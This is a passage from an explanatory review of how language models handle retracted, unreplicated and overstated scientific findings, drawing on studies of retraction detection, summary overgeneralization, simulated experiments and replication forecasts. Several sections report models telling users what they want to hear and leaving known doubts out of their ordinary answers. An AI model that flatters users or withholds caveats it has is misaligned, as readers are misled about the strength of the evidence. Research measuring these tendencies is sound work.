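Unlike a failed replication, a journal's decision to retract a paper is not always evidence against its claim. Journals retract papers for fraud and honest mistakes, but also for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations, which can leave the finding intact. Thelwall and colleagues left out claims whose papers had only duplication or ethics problems, but even a badly flawed paper can make a true claim. Another of the 61 was that lawns left unmown in May have more pollinators, which could be true whatever went wrong in the study. For many retracted claims, the right answer is that the study no longer counts as evidence either way.

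Poor performance on retractions is only loose evidence about how models treat findings that failed to replicate, partly because the two are documented differently. A retraction is one fact about one paper, often recorded in a notice of a few lines. The case against 5-HTTLPR is set out in long papers, with data and argument, so a model might have learned it thoroughly but learned almost nothing about retractions. Failed replications are, however, more open to dispute than retraction notices, which are unambiguous.

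### Few false alarms, except for one author

Thelwall did not ask about retraction directly in the 2025 study because "that's not what a user would do," as Khedkar reported in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. In the 2026 study, Thelwall did ask three open-weight models directly, and they denied the retraction of 82 to 88 percent of 161 retracted articles. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest, recognized 29 retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognized 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized 19.

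Thelwall also gave the models 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. With the full text in the prompt, the models wrongly labelled articles as retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Nearly as many answers were unusable because they were missing or did not follow the requested format.

That is low, but retractions are also rare. If a reader checked 10,000 papers, of which ten had been retracted, GPT-OSS would detect about two of the ten, given its detection rate of 18 percent, and raise about 11 false alarms. A flagged paper would then have about a 1 in 7 chance of having been retracted, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all the papers. That makes a warning worth the minute it takes to look the paper up, although Thelwall suggests that readers can safely ignore such warnings.

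Chatbots wrongly flag sound papers as retracted much more often when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues involving Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on the site's list. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references: 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 sound ones by Boldt, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5 percent of the other authors' papers.

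The chatbots were apparently marking papers down crudely, based on who wrote them. An unretracted paper by Boldt does deserve more suspicion than an average paper, but calling it retracted is a factual claim, and in these cases it was false. When the team queried seven of the chatbots again three months later, some replies described papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice, but when a model's answer is uncertain, hedging is more honest than a flat yes or no.

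### Why do models miss retractions?

Training cutoffs explain very little. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, and only three of the 61 claims came from papers retracted after that. Thelwall's later study used only papers retracted before October 2023, and all three models it tested had cutoffs at least nine months later.

Missing information about the retractions explains more. All three models missed 125 of the 161 retractions. All three identified 14, compared with an expected 0.5 if each model's successes had been unrelated to the others'. Some retractions must have left a strong enough trace in the training text for different companies' models to learn of them.

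The models' knowledge of retractions was often vague. When they correctly identified a paper as retracted, they usually gave the wrong reason and often named the wrong journal. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to "data fabrication", but according to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. A model could produce such an answer if it had learned that a paper was notorious without learning why.

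But a "no" doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned of the retraction either. The models often gave the reason that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, so they may have answered from that text alone. A model may also have learned of a retraction but be unable to connect the notice to the paper's title and abstract, or to its claims.

Jodi Schneider, an information scientist whom Khedkar interviewed, wasn't surprised by the 2025 results, because researchers themselves keep citing retracted work and because language models "tell us what we want to hear". This tendency to agree could explain many of the "true" answers, both to Cicek's hypotheses and to the 61 claims. Neither study ran the simple check of also asking about the opposite of each claim, which would show that a model is just agreeing if it says yes both to "green coffee extract reduces obesity" and to "green coffee extract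 does not reduce obesity".

The models mostly answered no when asked directly about retraction, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain those answers. They also often criticized papers. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97 percent of the articles in every journal, and GPT-OSS for 58 to 95 percent, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked a few of the claimed errors by hand and found some claims wrong, some trivial and some plausible. A model that reports clear errors in nearly every paper doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

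Models also seldom agree with obviously false statements. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept repeating the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of their responses. Refuted findings differ from such statements because they usually have published evidence in their favor. A tendency to agree probably does more harm when the training data supports both sides of a claim or contains little about it.

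A model may also have information about a paper's problems but leave it out of its answers. Two earlier results hint at this: none of the 6,510 quality reports mentioned a retraction, while recognition under direct questioning was 12 to 18 percent. The second study reused retracted articles from the first, but the two studies used different models. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) compared direct judgments with ordinary answers from the same models, using research questions that nobody had yet studied. When asked to judge 40 such questions, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98 percent as unstudied, but its ordinary answers to the same questions stated this plainly only 8 percent of the time. All six frontier systems in the study had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

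The models were bad at conveying that a question had not been studied, but when Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, they correctly reported in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers that it had been studied. This is indirect evidence, because an unstudied question isn't the same as a refuted finding, but a model with the same tendency would readily describe the early 5-HTTLPR papers and leave out how little survived the later tests. The tendency looks correctable. When Zyskind built the answer from the model's own judgment plus separate checks of the cited papers, Astra stated that a question was open 95 percent of the time.

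The effect of model size is less clear. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 mini are small models, and larger ones usually recall obscure facts better. Of Thelwall's three models, the largest recognized the most retractions, but the smallest came second. In Zyskind's study, which gave 22 models the same papers, the more capable models judged more accurately but also had larger reporting gaps. More capable models may therefore have more information about failed findings without mentioning the failures any more often.

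### Candidate genes and failed psychology findings

Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether current frontier models affirm refuted candidate-gene claims or psychology findings that failed to replicate. The closest tests use old models or different kinds of claim.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) and *Truth Forest* (2023) describe attempts to make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity as they answer. Both papers include a question about what law of human psychology the ego-depletion experiments established. LLaMA 2-Chat, an early open model, replied that they established "the law of psychological ego depletion". It also affirmed a principle based on power poses, the idea that expansive postures have psychological benefits, and said that a priming study had "conclusively established" its law.

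After the adjustment, the models answered that the ego-depletion experiments had not established a law. This is correct, but hardly any psychology experiment has established a law, so the answer doesn't show that the models knew about the failed replication. The question was also leading because it presupposed that a law exists. These examples show that models of that period could repeat such claims with full confidence, but not how often they did so.

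*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested models on popular beliefs, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, or that handwriting reveals personality. The psychological literature debunks these beliefs, and the paper took its examples from a book written to refute 50 of them. A model that trusted published psychology completely would reject these myths but also accept ego depletion, so rejecting the myths is not evidence that a model discounts a weak literature.

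In genetics, the nearest test is part of the biology study by Igoe and colleagues, in which models' probabilities were too low. Its genetic questions come from a catalog of significant GWAS associations. The team excluded the most heavily studied pairs of variant and trait so that the test would depend less on well-known associations. It also used equal numbers of supported and unsupported cases, although the catalog contains few natural negatives. These choices are sensible for testing whether a model can evaluate evidence, but they make the test unsuitable for finding out whether a model still affirms the claims of the candidate-gene papers, which concentrated on a few famous variants.

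### How long do findings about models last?

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 2-Chat are several generations old, so the results above need some discounting. To estimate how much, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. It fitted a trend to see how much of each original effect remained in September 2026, and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less was left.

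By this standard, 44 percent of the findings had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were about tasks models could not do, such as counting letters or keeping track of facts in a long document. Publication delays make the problem worse. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the study, gives the example of an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

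Without other information, a reader should expect an effect found in models from a year or two ago to be smaller now. The 78 percent of findings that expired or weakened is a rough guide, because widely cited findings may have attracted attention for their unusually large effects. An expired finding can also remain strong in some models.

If the models in the retraction tests hadn't learned about most of the retractions, newer and larger models have probably improved, and many chatbots can now look a paper up. The difficulty may instead lie in connecting a claim to a retraction notice. Queen and Zou found that questions requiring a model to combine two facts had become easier but were still not easy. Thelwall's 82 to 88 percent is probably too high for today's best models, though nobody has measured the new figure.

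The evidence on agreeableness is mixed. Six of Queen and Zou's 11 findings about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had strengthened. The finding about praise seems more relevant here, because someone who asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity isn't challenging the model and may be hoping for a yes.

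In a direct comparison over one year, the rate of wrong answers on Cicek's unsupported hypotheses fell only from 86.4 percent with GPT-3.5 to 83.6 percent with GPT-5 mini. Better models might not change this much, because "true" is a sensible guess when most published hypotheses are supported and the model must answer true or false. Zyskind's reporting gap is less likely to be out of date, since it appeared in GPT-6-Astra and five other frontier systems in November 2026.

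## Do models exaggerate beyond what the evidence shows?

When a model answers from memory, nobody can tell which text its confidence came from. Summaries are easier to check, because a reader can compare the summary with the paper and the paper with the evidence. If $C$ is the strength of a claim, then

$$C_{\text{answer}}-C_{\text{evidence}}=(C_{\text{text}}-C_{\text{evidence}})+(C_{\text{answer}}-C_{\text{text}})$$

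The first bracket on the right is confidence that the model copies from the literature, and the second is confidence that it adds.

Even a model that summarizes a paper accurately can greatly exaggerate the evidence, because the paper may already do so. Medical researchers call wording "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than its trial results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a finding that, in a sample of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, about 60 percent of abstracts contained spin. It also cites evidence that spin in cancer abstracts led clinicians and researchers to rate treatments as more beneficial.

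A text can overclaim even when its wording is cautious. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate the strength of claims in abstracts from many journals. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, and nearly all abstracts in most fields contained hedges such as "may". A model that copied only this wording would be more cautious about social science than about electronics. But much of the overclaiming in psychology consists of inflated effect sizes and unreported null results, which hedging doesn't correct. The ratings also come from a language model, which may have judged some claims by their topic rather than their wording.

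### Summaries broader than the papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how much models add. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. They counted a text's conclusion as "generalized" if it did any of these things:

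- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense, where the past tense would have limited it to the people in the study
- recommended an action, such as a particular therapy for a group of patients

Two experts coded the texts. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the other two.

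Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. The difference is clearest for the medical abstracts, because few of them had generalized conclusions. The table shows the share of texts with a generalized conclusion.

| 100 medical abstracts | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
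| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

On the simple request, the share of generalized conclusions rose from 20 percent in the abstracts to 89 percent in LLaMA 3.3's summaries, which is about 4.5 times as high. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the model's tendency to generalize as 39 times that of the abstracts, but 39 is an odds ratio.

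The older models also summarized the multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 percent of which already had generalized conclusions. That share rose only to 91 percent in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and fell to 83 percent in LLaMA 2's. For the medical abstracts, the share rose from 20 percent to 50 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and 51 percent with LLaMA 2. So these models broadened conclusions almost only where the authors had been careful, which would be expected if the models write about science in much the same style whatever the source.

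That style might come from post-training if human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest. Or it might come from pretraining, since so much scientific writing uses the generic present tense. In that case, a model's confidence could go beyond the paper it is summarizing and still come from the literature as a whole. Neither explanation has much to do with fields that replicate poorly, because the models broadened the conclusions of trials in the best medical journals.

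Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, but Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralize and treat Claude models as the exception, because the Claude summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Neither model's result meets the threshold of 0.025 that they set to allow for multiple tests (p = 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5). Calling Claude an exception is fair for Claude 2, but the share of generalized summaries rose with each Claude version, from 19 to 31 to 40 percent.

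### Expert summaries and the accuracy prompt

For 100 full articles on clinical studies, the team also had summaries that medical experts wrote for other clinicians in NEJM Journal Watch. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

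Journal Watch is a demanding standard, because press officers and journalists have stronger reasons than its writers to make a finding sound broad. Human summaries can be badly wrong, as with the press release that turned 153 extra citations into "153 times less." The comparison shows that these three models generalized more than careful experts, but they may not have generalized more than the typical human source.

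When the prompt said "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of generalized conclusions on the medical abstracts nearly doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but note that this explanation is untested. They tried only one accuracy prompt, so another wording might not increase the odds. Telling the model to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76 percent.

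The coding is based on grammar, so it gives equal weight to very different changes. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would be misled by this. Another abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which is a much larger change. Changes from description to recommendation, which could do the most harm, occurred in at most 5 percent of the older models' summaries of the 200 abstracts.

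Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were warranted, and they accept that some generalizing is necessary. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A doctor reads about a trial to treat other patients, so a summary that never went beyond the trial's participants would be of limited use. But someone who asks only for a summary can't tell which generalizations came from the paper and which the model added.

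### Newer models and missing caveats

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. An effect that old may well have weakened, judging by the retest, described earlier, of 50 findings about language models. Nobody seems to have published the same coding for the leading models of late 2026.

A related test of somewhat newer models found few outright errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers with experts' answers about papers on microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers each, though each model's true rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two distortions and GPT-5 Nano made seven, which affected GPT-5 Nano's judgment of how strong the evidence was.

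But in 64 to 68 of the 75 answers, each of the four models left out information that the experts had included. The two frontier models did so slightly more often than the smaller ones. Omissions matter because overly broad claims often result from a missing qualifier. A summary that leaves out "over 26 weeks" can be too broad even if every remaining word is correct.

Similar losses may be occurring in new papers. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became common writing aids. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed at about 9.3. This pattern is consistent with models removing hedges from drafts without adding assertive words. But other changes in how the field writes could also explain it, and the comparison covers only machine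 learning. If models are the cause, they are removing some of the authors' caution before the papers become training text for later models.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad claims like "parental warmth is protective" differently. It suggests that when developers train models to trust scientific sources in order to limit misinformation, they may also make the models too accepting of what those sources claim. It also points out that experts learn to correct for publication bias when they summarize several studies, but models may not. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus, and a broad claim with that much support may be reasonable.

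### Weak evidence placed in front of a model

A model could summarize every study faithfully and still give too much weight to the bad ones. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), using reviews by Cochrane, whose reviewers pool the studies of a treatment and grade how certain the evidence is. They turned the conclusions of 100 reviews into 284 questions, each asking how an outcome under one treatment compared with the same outcome under another. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and five possible answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

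DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, 62 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60 percent of the time. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they often picked a more definite answer. They also matched the reviewers less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Extra training on medical text did not help, and models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better.

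Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific skepticism. The pattern remained when they prompted the models to summarize each study's design and participants and to grade its evidence. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" best supports this conclusion, because it is a direct form of overclaiming. Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks.

One problem is how Polzak and colleagues measured agreement among studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion and 41 percent of the time when none did, which they interpret as a failure to evaluate evidence critically. But they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the review's conclusion from that study alone. When a question has only one study, the model is answering practically the same question twice, so its accuracy will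 be high when the study counts as agreeing and low when it doesn't, however skeptical the model is.

A pooled result can also disagree with every study behind it without any of the studies being flawed. Two small trials might each find a benefit that isn't statistically significant, while their pooled result is. A reader who distrusted both trials would answer "no difference" and be wrong. In such a case, the model needs to pool the results correctly, and more skepticism wouldn't help.

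The models also had less information than the reviewers. They got the full text of 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the rest. The team checked that the abstracts included the relevant numbers, but abstracts often omit how the researchers assigned patients to treatments or how many dropped out. Reviewers consider both when they judge a trial's quality, but a model can't discount a study for flaws that the abstract doesn't mention.

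On this benchmark, models did not become skeptical enough when the evidence was weak, though it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to credulity. A cleaner test would keep a study's result the same and change only its quality, such as by describing the same benefit in a blinded trial of 3,000 patients and in an unblinded trial of 30. A model that weighs quality should give a lower probability in the second case, and the size of the drop would show how much it discounts weaker studies. The 2026 appraisal test suggests that newer models can judge the strength of a paper when asked, but this doesn't mean they will do so in ordinary answers, as the tests with flawed science questions showed.

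### Simulated participants with oversized effects

Models also exaggerate when researchers use them in place of human participants. In a simulated experiment, a researcher describes a participant to the model, presents the text or scenario that a real participant would have seen, and records the answer. The researcher repeats this many times for each experimental condition and compares the average answers.

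In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) simulated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions. An earlier version, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used only GPT-4 on 154 of the experiments, and just 19 percent of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

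The simulated effects were mostly too large. Measured as Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation, they were two to three times the size of the originals. For example, multiplying the z of a 0.25 correlation by 2.5 gives a correlation of about 0.56, so an effect that explained 6 percent of the variation between people would seem to explain 32 percent.

This goes beyond copying, because a model that only reproduced the exaggeration in psychology papers would give effects about as large as the published ones. In the 2015 replication project, the published effects were about twice as large as those found in the replications. If that also holds for these experiments, the simulated effects would be four to six times too large.

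In 68 to 83 percent of cases where the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation found one. A possible reason besides bias, which Cui and colleagues mention, is that simulated participants give less noisy data than people. Suppose the real difference between two groups of 100 is 0.1 standard deviations, which a human study would detect about 11 percent of the time. If simulated participants vary a third as much but respond to the treatment by the same amount, the difference becomes 0.3 standard deviations, and the chance of a significant result rises to about 56 percent. Some of the unexpected results could therefore be small real effects that the human studies missed. Comparing the raw differences between conditions, instead of differences relative to the spread of answers, would show how much this matters.

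A small p-value from a simulation is weak evidence about people. It shows that the model's answers differ reliably between conditions, and a researcher can make the p-value smaller by collecting more answers from the same model, even if the model is wrong about human behavior.

The replication rates for main effects are also a little suspicious, since they are far above the 36 and 49 percent that the 2015 project and SCORE found with human participants. Some of the gap could arise because the sets of experiments differ and because less noisy data makes true effects easier to detect. But nobody has rerun all 156 experiments with people, so some of the agreement could come from models reproducing published results that wouldn't replicate with people.

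In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded test questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found clear differences between models' answers and people's. Even CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments, showed these differences. A model that relies on the familiar version of a question could produce this result, and would look much more accurate on published experiments than on new ones.

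*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these models, raises the same concern about experiments that may appear in training data. It recommends collecting answers from at least some real people so that researchers can estimate and correct the simulation's errors. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers still have little guidance on when simulations support conclusions about human behavior.

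### Good rankings, wrong sizes

A larger study used experiments much better suited to testing a model. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The version that *Nature* published in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran each experiment had preregistered it by recording their plan before they collected the data.

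GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in each condition. In the working paper, its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

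Despite the high correlations, GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the real effects of four messages are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is double the real effect. Such a model would help someone choose the best message, but its predictions would be misleading for deciding whether any of the messages was worth sending.

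These results can't show where the exaggeration came from. GPT-4 might have learned it from papers with inflated effects, or simulated people might react too uniformly to the experimental changes, which would enlarge the effects even if the published ones were accurate. Comparing topics would help separate these explanations. If the literature is responsible, the overestimates should be largest on topics where published effects shrank most in replications.

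Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also found that GPT-4 ranked effects well when forecasting a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the average forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so results can change greatly from one generation of models to the next.

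### Predicting papers or predicting the world

High scores at predicting results are harder to interpret when all the results come from published papers. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test of telling a real neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. A model with extra training on neuroscience reached 86 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

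Lennon (2024) reported that Luo contrasted this with models' "backward-looking ability to retrieve past information" and described the aim as predicting future outcomes. The Decoder went further and described the task as predicting whether experiments would support scientific hypotheses. But the correct answer on BrainBench is the result the authors reported, so a model can score well by learning what neuroscience papers usually report. That knowledge is useful, but where the papers are wrong, it differs from knowledge of how the brain works.

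Suppose a benchmark were built from the original psychology papers in the 2015 project, and each altered abstract turned a significant result into a null one or the reverse. A program that always picked the significant version would be right for 97 percent of the papers. If the replications supplied the correct answers, it would be right for only 36 percent. These figures don't apply to BrainBench, whose alterations are less crude and whose papers come from another field. But the example shows that a program can score very high without any ability to tell which findings replicate.

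Using papers published after a model's training data ended rules out memorization, but most of those papers will report positive results too. Preregistration addresses this bias toward positive results, provided the researchers report every planned outcome.

| Results in the test | Could the model have memorized them? | Does favoring publishable results help? |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the training cutoff | Yes | Yes |
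| Published after the cutoff | No | Yes |
| Preregistered and fully reported, public before the cutoff | Yes | Much less |
| Preregistered and fully reported, not public until after the cutoff | No | Much less |

The newer studies in Hewitt and colleagues' archive come closest to the last row. The high correlation for these studies is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned something about how Americans respond to surveys, beyond what gets published. It doesn't show that models can predict results in genetics or nutrition, since people write far more about their opinions than about the effects of a gene variant.

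A model can score well on background knowledge of a field and still be poor at estimating when its forecasts are reliable. In *SciPredict*, the test of forecasting in the natural sciences, Claude Opus 4.5 got 95 percent of the background knowledge questions right, and most of the other models scored above 90 percent. Yet, as described earlier, the models' predictability ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

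Preregistered results are also better for detecting exaggeration. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, the published papers report 0.2, and a model has learned the published figure. The model's prediction of 0.2 would look perfect when compared with the papers. Only a comparison with results that nobody had selected would show that the prediction was twice the true size.

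## Can models predict which findings will replicate?

To discount a weak literature well, a model has to lower its confidence in the findings that won't replicate while staying confident in those that will. If it gives every finding the same probability of replicating, even a well-calibrated one, it can't help a reader decide whether to rely on a particular paper.

Replication projects allow a fair test of whether models can predict replication, because forecasters can record their predictions before the results come out. Researchers have been making such forecasts since 2012, so there is a human baseline.

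### How well researchers do

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of 103 findings from four replication projects, including the 2015 psychology project and Many Labs 2. Researchers first answered a survey about each finding, then traded in a prediction market where a contract paid out only if the finding replicated. The contract's final price can therefore be read as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate. The survey answers implied that 61 percent of the findings would replicate and the market prices implied 63 percent, but 49 percent did.

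People who work in these fields overestimated how many findings would replicate by 12 to 14 percentage points. Part of this may not be their fault, because two of the projects had limited power and may have missed some real effects. Still, a model that overestimated by the same amount would be no more overconfident than the researchers. The researchers also expected different replication rates in different fields. Their market forecasts were 56 percent for the psychology findings and 75 percent for those from experimental economics, compared with actual rates of 38 and 61 percent. Both forecasts were too high, but the 19-point difference between them was close to the actual difference of 23 points.

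If a price of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of success, the market predictions were correct for about 73 percent of the findings and the survey predictions for about 66 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The markets' predictions of failure were much more accurate than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, 28 did, while only 47 of the 72 predicted to succeed replicated.

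The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys. If every market price had been 14 points lower, the average price would have matched the replication rate, and the markets' score would have improved to about 0.17.

A newer test by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, had less impressive results. Market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Survey forecasts correlated at 0.26, with an interval that included zero. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence and note that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

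SCORE, the DARPA program, collected human forecasts on a larger scale. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets, and another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim in a structured way. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against 37 replications. The usual measure of discrimination in this work is ROC-AUC, the probability that a forecaster scores a randomly chosen finding that replicated higher than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both teams had a median ROC-AUC of 0.76 across their methods of combining forecasts. Median accuracy was 73 percent for Replication Markets and 68 percent for repliCATS.

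An accuracy of 73 percent over only 37 replications has a wide interval, from about 57 to 85 percent. The Center for Open Science quotes higher accuracies, 76 and 78 percent, but these come from each group's best-performing metric. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three quarters of the time over 132 replications, close to the markets' record in the older projects.

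### Machine forecasts before 2025

An early model reportedly predicted replication as well as prediction markets did, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.78. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, a 2019 conference abstract, describes training the model on 96 replicated studies and testing it on 317 others.

SCORE's own machine forecasts did not support this. Three teams built systems using simulated markets, features such as sample size, and networks of related claims. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the systems came modestly close to the distribution of human judgments but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. This may be partly because SCORE had many expert judgments and few replication outcomes, so the teams designed the systems to predict what experts would say. A system that does this perfectly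 also copies the experts' optimism. "We're not there yet," Brian Nosek, a leader of the project, told The New York Times.

A model can also learn cues that have little to do with whether an effect is real. One well-known model was trained on the text of 388 replicated studies and then estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found that the model's training data contained duplicate papers and that its predictions correlated with language style. Duplicates can make a model look more accurate than it is, because it may be tested on papers it saw in training.

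The correlation with style is harder to judge. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* found that a paper's text improves predictions for held-out studies even after accounting for many facts about the study, its authors and its topic. Style may therefore be a real signal, perhaps because researchers write differently when their results are shaky. But the signal is fragile, because authors who have a language model polish every draft will change the style without changing the evidence. Researchers could test how much a forecasting system depends on style by rewriting the same abstract in several ways and checking whether the forecast changes.

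Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets in 2023 on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. Some markets contained only researchers, some only machine traders, and some both. Each machine trader was a simple program, not a language model, tied to one of 402 earlier replications. It bought contracts on papers that resembled that replication on 41 measured features.

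Left to themselves, the programs predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. Their prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they barely distinguished one claim from another. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the programs alone, based on the average distance between price and outcome. The Brier scores, which can be worked out from the published prices, are less encouraging:

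| Market | Claims | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 |
| Programs and researchers | 30 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Researchers only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 |

None of these is meaningfully better than answering 0.5 every time. Each field had only five claims, so the paper's comparisons between fields are mostly noise.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

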